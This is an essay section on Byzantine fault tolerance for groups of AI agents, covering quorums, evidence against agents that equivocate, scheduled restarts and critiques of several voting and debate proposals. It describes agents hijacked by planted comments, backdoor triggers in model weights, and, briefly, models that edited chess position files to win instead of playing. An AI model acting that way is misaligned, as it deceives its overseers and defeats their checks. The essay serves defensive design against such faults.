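An agent that withholds messages from only some others is especially hard to punish. *Vigil* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a single attacker withholds messages from at most f honest agents, outsiders can't distinguish it from an honest agent. If B and C complain that F sends them nothing, outsiders can't tell whether F is hijacked or B and C are lying. Ordinary message loss also produces complaints, so requiring more of them helps only if the threshold is high enough. In tests where the network lost 2% of messages, a threshold of f + 1 accusers led to false accusations against 91.2% of honest nodes, while requiring a majority reduced this to 0.002%.

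A designer can make some bad behaviour provable by tightening the protocol. PeerReview can't expose a member of a shared storage system for contributing no space if the rules allow it, but it can if the rules require a minimum. The protocol could also require the seven agents to list the files they read before approving a change, with a hash of each. An agent that invented a file would then leave proof. But an agent that reads the right files and draws the wrong conclusion still hasn't broken any rule, whether it made a mistake or an attacker told it to approve.

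### What two conflicting decisions prove

If more than two of the seven agents are hijacked, contrary to the designer's assumption, the group could both approve and reject the same change. Each decision needs five signed votes, so if both sets of votes come from the same view, at least 5 + 5 − 7 = 3 agents signed both. A non-faulty agent votes only once per view, so every agent that signed both is faulty, and anyone can verify this from the ten signatures.

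Liars can avoid voting twice in one view by waiting for the leader to change. Suppose X, Y and Z are hijacked and slow messages keep C and D out of touch:

1. In view 0, agents A, B, X, Y and Z sign "commit" messages for approval, and A decides to approve.
2. In view 1, X, Y and Z tell the new leader that they had not prepared anything. C and D truthfully report the same, which makes five reports.
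3. The leader is now free to propose "reject". C, D, X, Y and Z vote for it, and C decides to reject.

*BFT Protocol Forensics* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) shows how to identify the culprits in such cases. X, Y and Z signed "commit" messages in view 0 and then signed reports that contradict them. An investigator compares the two sets of five signatures and again finds at least three agents in both. The leader's message contains the evidence from view 1, so the investigator needs only one honest agent that kept that message.

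This works for PBFT with up to 2f faulty agents, or four out of seven. It also depends on details that don't affect ordinary operation. For example, HotStuff, a later leader-based protocol, provides much better evidence if each vote also includes the view number of the earlier votes that justified it.

| Protocol, f = 2 | Agents | Most culprits that evidence can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| PBFT, every message signed | 7 | 3 |
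| PBFT, some votes authenticated with shared keys | 7 | 0 |
| HotStuff, with the extra view number | 7 | 3 |
| HotStuff, without it or an equivalent link | 7 | 1 |
| Any protocol for 2f + 1 agents with firm deadlines | 5 | 1 |

Votes authenticated with shared keys prove nothing to a third party. Castro and Liskov chose them for speed in *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System*. But signing takes very little time compared with a model call, so AI agents should sign every vote. The last row shows a hidden drawback of using deadlines to reduce the group from seven agents to five. After a conflict, the operator may be able to prove at most one agent guilty, even with the records of every honest agent.

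Even under signed PBFT, five liars out of seven can form a quorum without any honest agent and rewrite the group's history, so the evidence can't show an outsider which version is genuine. *Polygraph* (Civit, Gilbert and Gramoli, 2021) avoids this limit by making everyone who needs the proof a member of the group. If two honest members decide differently, every honest member eventually holds proof against at least a third of the group, or at least three of seven agents, however many are faulty. No protocol can guarantee proof against more than three, because three liars are enough to cause the conflict and any others could stay silent.

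Polygraph's communication grows with the fourth power of the group's size, which is no worse than PBFT's by the same measure. In a test on 80 machines, a blockchain that used Polygraph processed more than 10,000 transactions per second.

Civit and colleagues also prove that, under partial synchrony, agents can't count on having evidence before the conflict occurs. If they could, an agent about to make the second decision could check the evidence and stop, and the group would remain safe with a third or more of its members faulty, which the P, Q and R argument rules out.

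*Scalable Accountable Byzantine Agreement and Beyond* (Civit, Collins and colleagues, 2026) shows how to add this kind of proof to any existing agreement protocol with one extra round before the decision becomes final. In a group of seven, for example, each agent signs its result, sends it to everyone, and waits for five matching signatures before acting. Two agents can then act on conflicting results only if at least three agents signed both, whatever happened earlier in the protocol. To discover the conflict, the agents also have to pass on the sets of signatures they relied on.

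### Repairing agents on a schedule

Scheduled restarts can clean hijacked agents that leave no evidence, and they also change the period over which f limits faults. In *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System*, Castro and Liskov (2000) apply the limit to each window of vulnerability, roughly the time it takes to restore the whole group. The system can tolerate any number of faults over its lifetime if fewer than a third of the copies become faulty within any one window.

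If an operator restarts one of the seven agents every ten minutes, each agent gets a clean start every 70 minutes. An attacker that needs three agents must then hijack all three within about 70 minutes, instead of hijacking one a month. Castro and Liskov warn that a denial-of-service attack can lengthen this period, although they say the system can detect and respond to such attacks.

An agent that is restarting can't vote. If two hijacked agents are silent and an honest one restarts, only four remain, one short of the quorum, and decisions have to wait. The restart must also preserve the agent's record of what it has signed. Without that record, an honest agent may later sign the opposite vote, which would count as proof that it is faulty.

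Restarting an agent with an empty context removes injected instructions, but it doesn't remove a fault in the model's weights. If someone trained a hidden trigger into the model, or the model consistently misreads a certain kind of database change, the restarted agent has the same fault. The operator has to repair the model or replace it with one that doesn't share the fault. Scheduled restarts are also too slow against a planted comment that all seven agents read within a minute, because all seven become faulty in the same window.

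### When the group has a single output

In the standard consensus task, each agent makes its own decision and acts on it. Many groups of AI agents instead share control of one output, such as an answer to a customer or a command to a database. It isn't obvious how much of the theory applies to them. The problem becomes clearer if the designer treats composing an output and releasing it as separate steps.

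Releasing a script can be easier than reaching consensus if the release channel is trustworthy. Suppose a deployment tool runs a script once any four of the seven agents have signed that exact text. Because there is only one tool and it acts only once, it can't make conflicting decisions. Three hijacked agents can't release a script alone, and the four honest agents can release one without them, even when messages are late. This needs only n ≥ 2f + 1. A rejected script never runs, so nobody has to decide when voting has ended. However, the tool must never be faulty, and replacing it with several tools that must agree brings back the full consensus problem. If the three hijacked agents withhold their signatures, a single honest agent that wrongly objects can also block a good script.

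Composing the output is harder because the agents' contributions have to become one text. If one agent merges seven drafts, it can add a line that none of the others wrote. Approval of the separate drafts doesn't cover that line, so every agent needs to check the merged text and sign its hash. Code can merge lists of separate facts with a fixed rule. With f = 2, it could keep every finding that at least three agents report, so each has at least one honest source.

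The signatures or replies also have to reach whoever acts on them. Once a group has decided with PBFT, a client can accept the result after f + 1 matching replies, here three, because at least one comes from a non-faulty agent. The five non-faulty agents all reply eventually, so the client always gets three. Before the group has decided, three matching votes are not enough to establish the outcome, because three agents may honestly vote "approve" while three others vote "reject".

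If an orchestrator collects the replies and sends the client only the result, the client depends entirely on the orchestrator. A hijacked orchestrator can report an approval that never happened, and a crashed one can stop the group even though all seven agents are working. The designer can limit the damage by having the orchestrator forward the agents' signed replies for the client to check. The orchestrator can then delay or withhold a result but can't invent one, and if it fails, any agent can deliver the same signatures.

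Sheng and colleagues describe a version of PBFT in which the leader combines the votes into one compact signature with a list of who signed. Some systems instead use a threshold signature, which proves that enough members signed but doesn't identify them. A threshold signature is convenient for a single output channel, but it removes the evidence that would expose members who signed conflicting votes.

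### A rule for combining them

The choice depends mainly on whether the group can undo the harm before it spreads. A workable rule has four parts:

1. If the group can't undo an action, it should mask faults and act only after a quorum has agreed.
2. If the group can undo the action, and checks will finish in time, one agent can act immediately while at least f others audit its log.
3. If there is proof against an agent, the operator should remove it and add a replacement. If there is only suspicion, the operator should restart or investigate the agent but leave the group's size and quorum unchanged.
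4. The operator should restart all agents on a schedule, because some faults leave no evidence.

The database change can use both approaches. One agent could first rename the column on its own, since the agents can reverse this within seconds if a service fails. Deleting the data a week later would need five votes. The delay gives auditors time to find a service that still uses the column.

A combination that uses fewer resources is to mask only crashes and detect all other faults. A single Byzantine member can cause crash-tolerant protocols such as Raft and Paxos to make conflicting decisions. *CFT-Forensics* (2023) adds proof of which member was at fault. This may suit agents whose work is easy to reverse, but not a group that can delete customer data.

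Suspicion of an agent can still be useful if the protocol doesn't depend on it being right. *Resilient Byzantine Agreement with Predictions* (2026) studies agreement using predictions that may be perfect, chosen by an attacker, or anything in between. A designer could use a similar hint, such as an unusual pattern of votes, to decide which agent to audit or restart first.

The third part of the rule keeps false accusations from weakening the group, as can happen when an orchestrator drops slow agents. Removing an agent proven to be faulty is safe. If at most two of seven agents are faulty (f = 2) and an operator removes a faulty one, the remaining six include at most one faulty agent, which they can tolerate.

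## Checking a design that claims to escape the limits

A proven limit applies to every design that satisfies the theorem's premises. If a design seems to escape the limit, either it changes a premise, for example by adding a component that everyone trusts, or its designer has overlooked a fault. A reviewer can find out which by making seven checks, in order because the later ones depend on the earlier answers.

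### Seven checks

1. Name the decision and its validity rule. Then look for a bad outcome that the rule still permits, because the protocol won't prevent it.
2. List who can equivocate. The list includes any agent that can reach a signing key or send messages directly, and any orchestrator that relays unsigned messages.
3. State the timing assumption. The code is a better guide than the documentation. If agents act without a late message and can't correct the result afterwards, the design relies on a firm deadline.
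4. List the fault sets, the groups of agents that one cause could make faulty together. Look for shared models, providers, data sources, servers and passwords.
5. Compute the quorum. No fault set may contain a whole quorum. Any two quorums must share a non-faulty agent, whichever fault set fails. A quorum must also remain when any one fault set is silent.
6. Say what happens when no quorum forms. The group may wait, revise the proposal or ask a person, but it must not lower the quorum or count silence as approval.
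7. Identify every trusted part. Imagine that an attacker controls one component at a time, including the program that counts the votes. If that alone lets a wrong decision through, the design trusts that component.

A design can tolerate f faulty agents with fewer than 3f + 1 agents in total only if it solves a weaker task, assumes milder faults, uses signed messages that arrive by a known deadline, or relies on a trusted component. If the reviewer finds none of these, the claim is wrong.

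### The seven database agents

Suppose the documentation says that the seven database agents tolerate two faults with a quorum of five. The configuration files show that five agents are copies of one model and the other two are copies of a second model.

The design passes the first three checks. The agents must all approve or all reject, and must follow the non-faulty agents whenever those are unanimous. Each agent signs its own votes and sends them directly, so a hijacked agent can send conflicting votes to different agents. The agents call commercial models over the internet, so partial synchrony is a fair description. Under these conditions, seven agents with a quorum of five tolerate two agents that an attacker takes over separately, for example by stealing their keys.

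The fourth check changes the result. A planted comment that hijacks one copy of a model will probably hijack the others, because they run the same model with similar prompts. The fault sets are therefore the five copies of the first model and the two copies of the second. Five faulty agents are enough to meet the quorum, so a harmful change can run with five valid signatures even if both agents on the second model reject it. The same can happen without an attacker if the first model misjudges the change, since all five copies may then approve it.

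A higher quorum doesn't solve the problem:

| Quorum | Can the five copies approve a change alone? | Can they lead the other two agents to opposite decisions? | Silent agents needed to stop the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| 6 | No | Yes | 2 |
| 7 | No | No | 1 |

With a quorum of six, the five copies can sign "approve" with one of the other two agents and "reject" with the other. Only requiring unanimity prevents this, but it lets any single agent block every change. An outage at the first model's provider would also leave two working agents, too few for any of these quorums.

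### A redesign with four model families

In the new design, four agents, each from a different model family, vote with a quorum of three. The other three agents still manage their services but no longer vote. A deployment tool runs the change only after it checks three signed approvals and a deterministic test passes. Every agent waits for the tool's signed report before adjusting its services.

This group tolerates one faulty voter. The other three can form a quorum without it. Any two sets of three voters share at least two, and at least one of those is not faulty, so the group can't approve two different scripts under the same change number. A faulty family supplies only one of the three approvals that a change needs. The new claim is narrower than the old one. The group tolerates one faulty family or one hijacked voter, but not a faulty family and a hijacked voter from another family.

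The test is an ordinary program that runs the script on a copy of the database, replays the past month's queries in their original order, and fails if a query returns an error or any other column changes. It is meant to catch a mistake that several families share. A formula in *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (Prifti, De Meo and Provetti, 2026) shows why this matters. If each of K checkers misses a defect with probability p, and in a fraction ρ of cases they all succeed or fail together, the probability that they all miss it is ρp + (1 − ρ)p^K.

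Three checkers that each miss 20% of defects would all miss the same 0.8% of defects if ρ is 0, 6.6% if ρ is 0.3, and 20% if ρ is 1. Adding a test that catches 90% of the defects all three checkers missed would reduce the 6.6% to about 0.7%. But a test that an agent wrote from the same mistaken reading of the request might catch none of them.

When a check fails, Prifti and colleagues allow only two responses: an agent repairs the work and resubmits it, up to a fixed number of times, or a person decides. Refused work never runs by default. For the database change, a person also decides if three approvals don't arrive in time. The tool must record a cancellation, or a late third approval could still let the change run.

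This policy makes it easy to stop the group. In simulations with five checkers that could each veto a task, one that always vetoed blocked every good task under all four voting rules tested. Prifti and colleagues accept this because a person can see a blocked task and find the checker responsible, whereas a defect that passes goes unnoticed.

The redesign still depends on several assumptions:

| Assumption | If it is false |
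|---|---|
| At most one voter is faulty for any one change | A harmful change may get three approvals, and only the test can stop it |
| The test covers the damage | A yearly job that uses the column, absent from the past month's queries, fails later |
| The agents can't alter the tool or the test | One hijacked agent may be able to run any change |
| The tool is the only route to the database | An agent that has the password can drop the column without a vote |
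| Messages eventually arrive within the timeouts | The group waits for a person, but nothing wrong runs |

The first assumption is the weakest, because all four voters read the same files. A planted comment that works on two of the families exceeds the limit. The third and fourth assumptions match conditions in a proof by Prifti and colleagues that no agent can skip a required check. The proof holds only if agents can't forge approvals, use tools outside their assigned set, or bypass the controlling program. Prifti and colleagues cite an experiment in which models told to win at chess edited the files that stored the position instead of playing from it.

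### Do the limits hold however capable the agents become?

In a post on kirancodes.me, Kiran Gopinathan argues against the expectation that the next generation of models will solve coordination. Many different programs would satisfy a request for a recipe-tracking app, he says, so agents that each write one part must agree on which program they are building. He argues that this is a consensus problem, and that its limits will remain however capable the agents become.

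Gopinathan is right that intelligence does not appear in either theorem. But a better model may misread requests less often, which would lower the f that a designer has to plan for, and he accepts that smarter agents may improve the constants. The limits rule out certain guarantees, but large programs are still possible. Human programmers built the Linux kernel under the same limits.

A team can avoid the consensus problem by letting one agent make the decision. Cognition, a company that builds AI coding agents, describes a setup in which several agents contribute ideas but only one writes. A team using this design has to trust the writer, because the other agents can't outvote it. Gopinathan objects that a supervisor who merges everyone's work must discard some of it when two changes conflict. This is a real drawback, but the consensus theorems still don't apply, because the agents don't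 have to agree.

In applying FLP, he overlooks two ways to avoid its limit. The first is randomness. FLP applies only to deterministic protocols, and language models usually choose their words partly at random. Randomness from a pseudo-random generator can still help, even though a run with a known seed is deterministic. For each seed, some order of messages prevents a decision, but an attacker that doesn't know the seed can't aim for that order. However, randomness helps only in a protocol that uses it at the right step, as Ben-Or's does, and an open conversation between models does not.

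The other way to escape the limits is to use timeouts. Gopinathan assumes unlimited delay, but a designer can limit the delay by having ordinary code handle the protocol's messages and set a time limit on every tool call. He mentions partial synchrony only as further reading. A language model may return a different verdict when the code retries a call, so the code should store the first completed verdict and reuse it after a restart.

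Gopinathan also treats an agent that misreads the request as Byzantine, and concludes that consensus is impossible if more than (n − 1)/3 agents misread it. This doesn't follow, because an agent that misreads the request still runs the protocol correctly. All seven database agents could misread the change and still agree. In *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 8*, Meiklejohn (2026) points out that AI agents differ from the nodes of a distributed system because their errors are semantic, but he considers the underlying coordination problems the same.

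Misreadings can make the group's decision worse, especially when copies of one model misread a request in the same way. Counting agents that misread a request towards the fault count f is a cautious way to plan for this, but it doesn't limit what the group can agree on.

The post also states the Byzantine requirement as n > 3f + 1 instead of n ≥ 3f + 1, although Gopinathan's fraction, (n − 1)/3, is correct. The post leaves out the condition that messages are unsigned for the synchronous system he describes.

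### Can tests turn misreadings into crashes?

Gopinathan proposes checking agents' work with tests, static analysis and formal verification. An agent whose work fails a check stops or tries again instead of continuing with a misreading. This changes the fault assumption from Byzantine to crash, which lowers the number of agents required under partial synchrony from 3f + 1 to 2f + 1.

The change is justified for misreadings that the test catches, provided the agent can't alter or ignore the test, but not for hijacked agents. The test checks the program an agent wrote, not the messages it sends, so a hijacked agent can submit working code and still send conflicting votes to different agents. A group that may contain such an agent has to keep its Byzantine quorum.

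An experiment by Prifti and colleagues gives some idea of how much checking helps. They used 191 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports with hidden tests. An agent fixed 50.3% of the bugs both without guidance and when prompted to make the smallest possible fix. It fixed 67.0% when a checker also sent back fixes that didn't follow that instruction. With a much weaker model, the checker made no significant difference, and the agent used up all four repair attempts on 47 of 99 tasks.

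This experiment shows that capable agents can use criticism to repair their work. It doesn't measure how many misreadings a strict test would turn into crashes, because the checker was itself a language model and a fix that it kept rejecting could still go through.

### Redundant AI modules that vote

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose running several AI modules in parallel and acting only on what enough of them agree on. They keep the 3f + 1 requirement, so tolerating one fault takes four modules. The modules can run PBFT or send their outputs to a separate program that counts the votes. deVadoss and Artzt recommend modules with different designs and training data. They point to the Space Shuttle, where four computers ran the same software and a fifth ran independently written software as a backup.

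This proposal changes none of the theorem's premises when it uses PBFT. Using a separate vote counter instead adds a trusted part, which is reasonable if the counter is small enough to test thoroughly. Both versions rely on diversity to keep the number of simultaneous failures within f. deVadoss and Artzt acknowledge that one shared flaw can void the guarantee, and that modules with the same flawed objective can agree on a bad decision. The experiments with N-version programming support this caution.

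Some of the paper's details fail the quorum check. With five modules and f = 1, it allows the system to act after "at least 3 (or 4)" approvals. Two sets of three out of five may share only one module, and that module may be faulty, so four approvals are needed to rule out conflicting decisions. Three are enough only if a single trusted controller acts once on each decision. The paper also claims that the modules will agree on a correct outcome as long as most of them are correct, but three correct modules out of five can't guarantee agreement when the other two are Byzantine. In another example, three copies of an AI assistant compare answers, but the paper's own formula requires four to tolerate a single fault.

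A self-driving car example shows why the validity rule is worth checking. Four modules identify an object on the road as a plastic bag, and one identifies it as a person. The four outvote the one, so the car doesn't brake. The majority is right in this example, but four modules with a shared blind spot would cast the same votes. deVadoss and Artzt note elsewhere that a high threshold can miss a hazard that only one specialised module detects. A designer could let a single warning slow the car while the other modules check again, though one faulty module could then slow it for no reason.

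### Weighting votes by diversity

*Coordination is Self-Defeating* (2026), a post on the Ethereum research forum ethresear.ch, claims to replace the assumption of an honest supermajority with a proof. Validators are the members of a blockchain that vote on its contents. The proposed system compares each validator's record of recent outputs with the group's median record, then sets the validator's voting weight to its stake multiplied by 1 minus the correlation between the two.

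The proof defines coordination as the attackers' average correlation with the group's median. As this correlation approaches 1, their weight approaches zero. The algebra is correct, but the definition only works if colluding attackers resemble the whole group. Attackers coordinate by acting like one another, and they can do that while differing from everyone else. The members that resemble the median are usually non-faulty, since non-faulty members tend to give similar answers to the same questions.

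Suppose the rule applies to seven agents with equal stakes. Two hijacked agents have identical records that are uncorrelated with the median:

| | Five non-faulty agents | Two hijacked agents |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the median | 0.9 | 0 |
| Weight of each agent | 0.1 | 1 |
| Total weight | 0.5 | 2 |
| Share of the vote | 20% | 80% |

Without the weighting, the hijacked pair would have 29% of the vote. If all seven agents had the same record, every weight would be zero and the group couldn't decide anything. Under the post's formula, an attacker that moves towards the honest group loses weight because its correlation with the median rises, although the post says it gains weight.

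A second rule, meant to stop attackers that lie in different ways, excludes any value too far from the weighted average. This works only if the average is already close to the truth. If the five non-faulty agents report that four services write to the column and the hijacked pair reports none, the weighted average is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. With a permitted distance of 1, the rule accepts the false reports and excludes the true ones.

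*Coordination is Self-Defeating* concedes that validators with independent histories could coordinate a first attack before their weights fall. It argues that coordination leaves traces beforehand and gives a formula, without supporting data, under which the chance of detection is 63% after 1,000 recorded events per validator. But AI agents that read the same planted comment can all become faulty at once, with no preparation to detect. The post also reports that the system would have blocked seven past thefts from blockchain services, but that result concerns when the system withholds a valuation, not whether colluding voters lose influence.

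The change of premise is therefore unjustified. A designer worried about similar agents can instead act on known causes by listing agents that share a model or a source as one fault set before any vote.

### A debate before a trusted judge

In *AI Agents Trustworthiness Through Adversarial Debate*, Ou (2026) proposes replacing voting with a debate between agents. One agent writes the code, a second attacks it, and the first defends each claim. A person then inspects only the disputes that remain. Ou acknowledges that the design relaxes the need for an honest majority by assuming a trusted observer.

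That tradeoff can be worthwhile for the database change. A critic that finds a service using the column can name the file and line for the receiver to check, so one honest critic is enough, as with other checkable answers.

Ou argues that rewarding disagreement enforces independence. The reward gives the critic a reason to look for problems, but it doesn't supply knowledge the critic lacks. If both agents rely on the same outdated list of services, neither will mention the missing service, and the judge will see no dispute. A hijacked critic can also stay silent about a real flaw or overwhelm the judge with false objections.

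Ou also cites in support the theorem on probabilistically checkable proofs, which says that a proof can be written in a form where a few random checks expose an error with high probability. This works because the encoding spreads any error throughout the text, but ordinary code isn't encoded this way. If one line in 1,000 is harmful, checking 20 random lines finds it only 2% of the time. A debate about code therefore needs a critic that can locate the harmful line, rather than random checks.

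The designer also has to prevent tampering with the debate before it reaches the judge. An orchestrator that relays unsigned arguments could invent a concession or remove an objection, so both agents should sign what they say. If the judge is a person with no deadline, a disputed change may wait indefinitely. That does little harm when the change only removes an unused column, but it would make the method unsuitable for urgent repairs.
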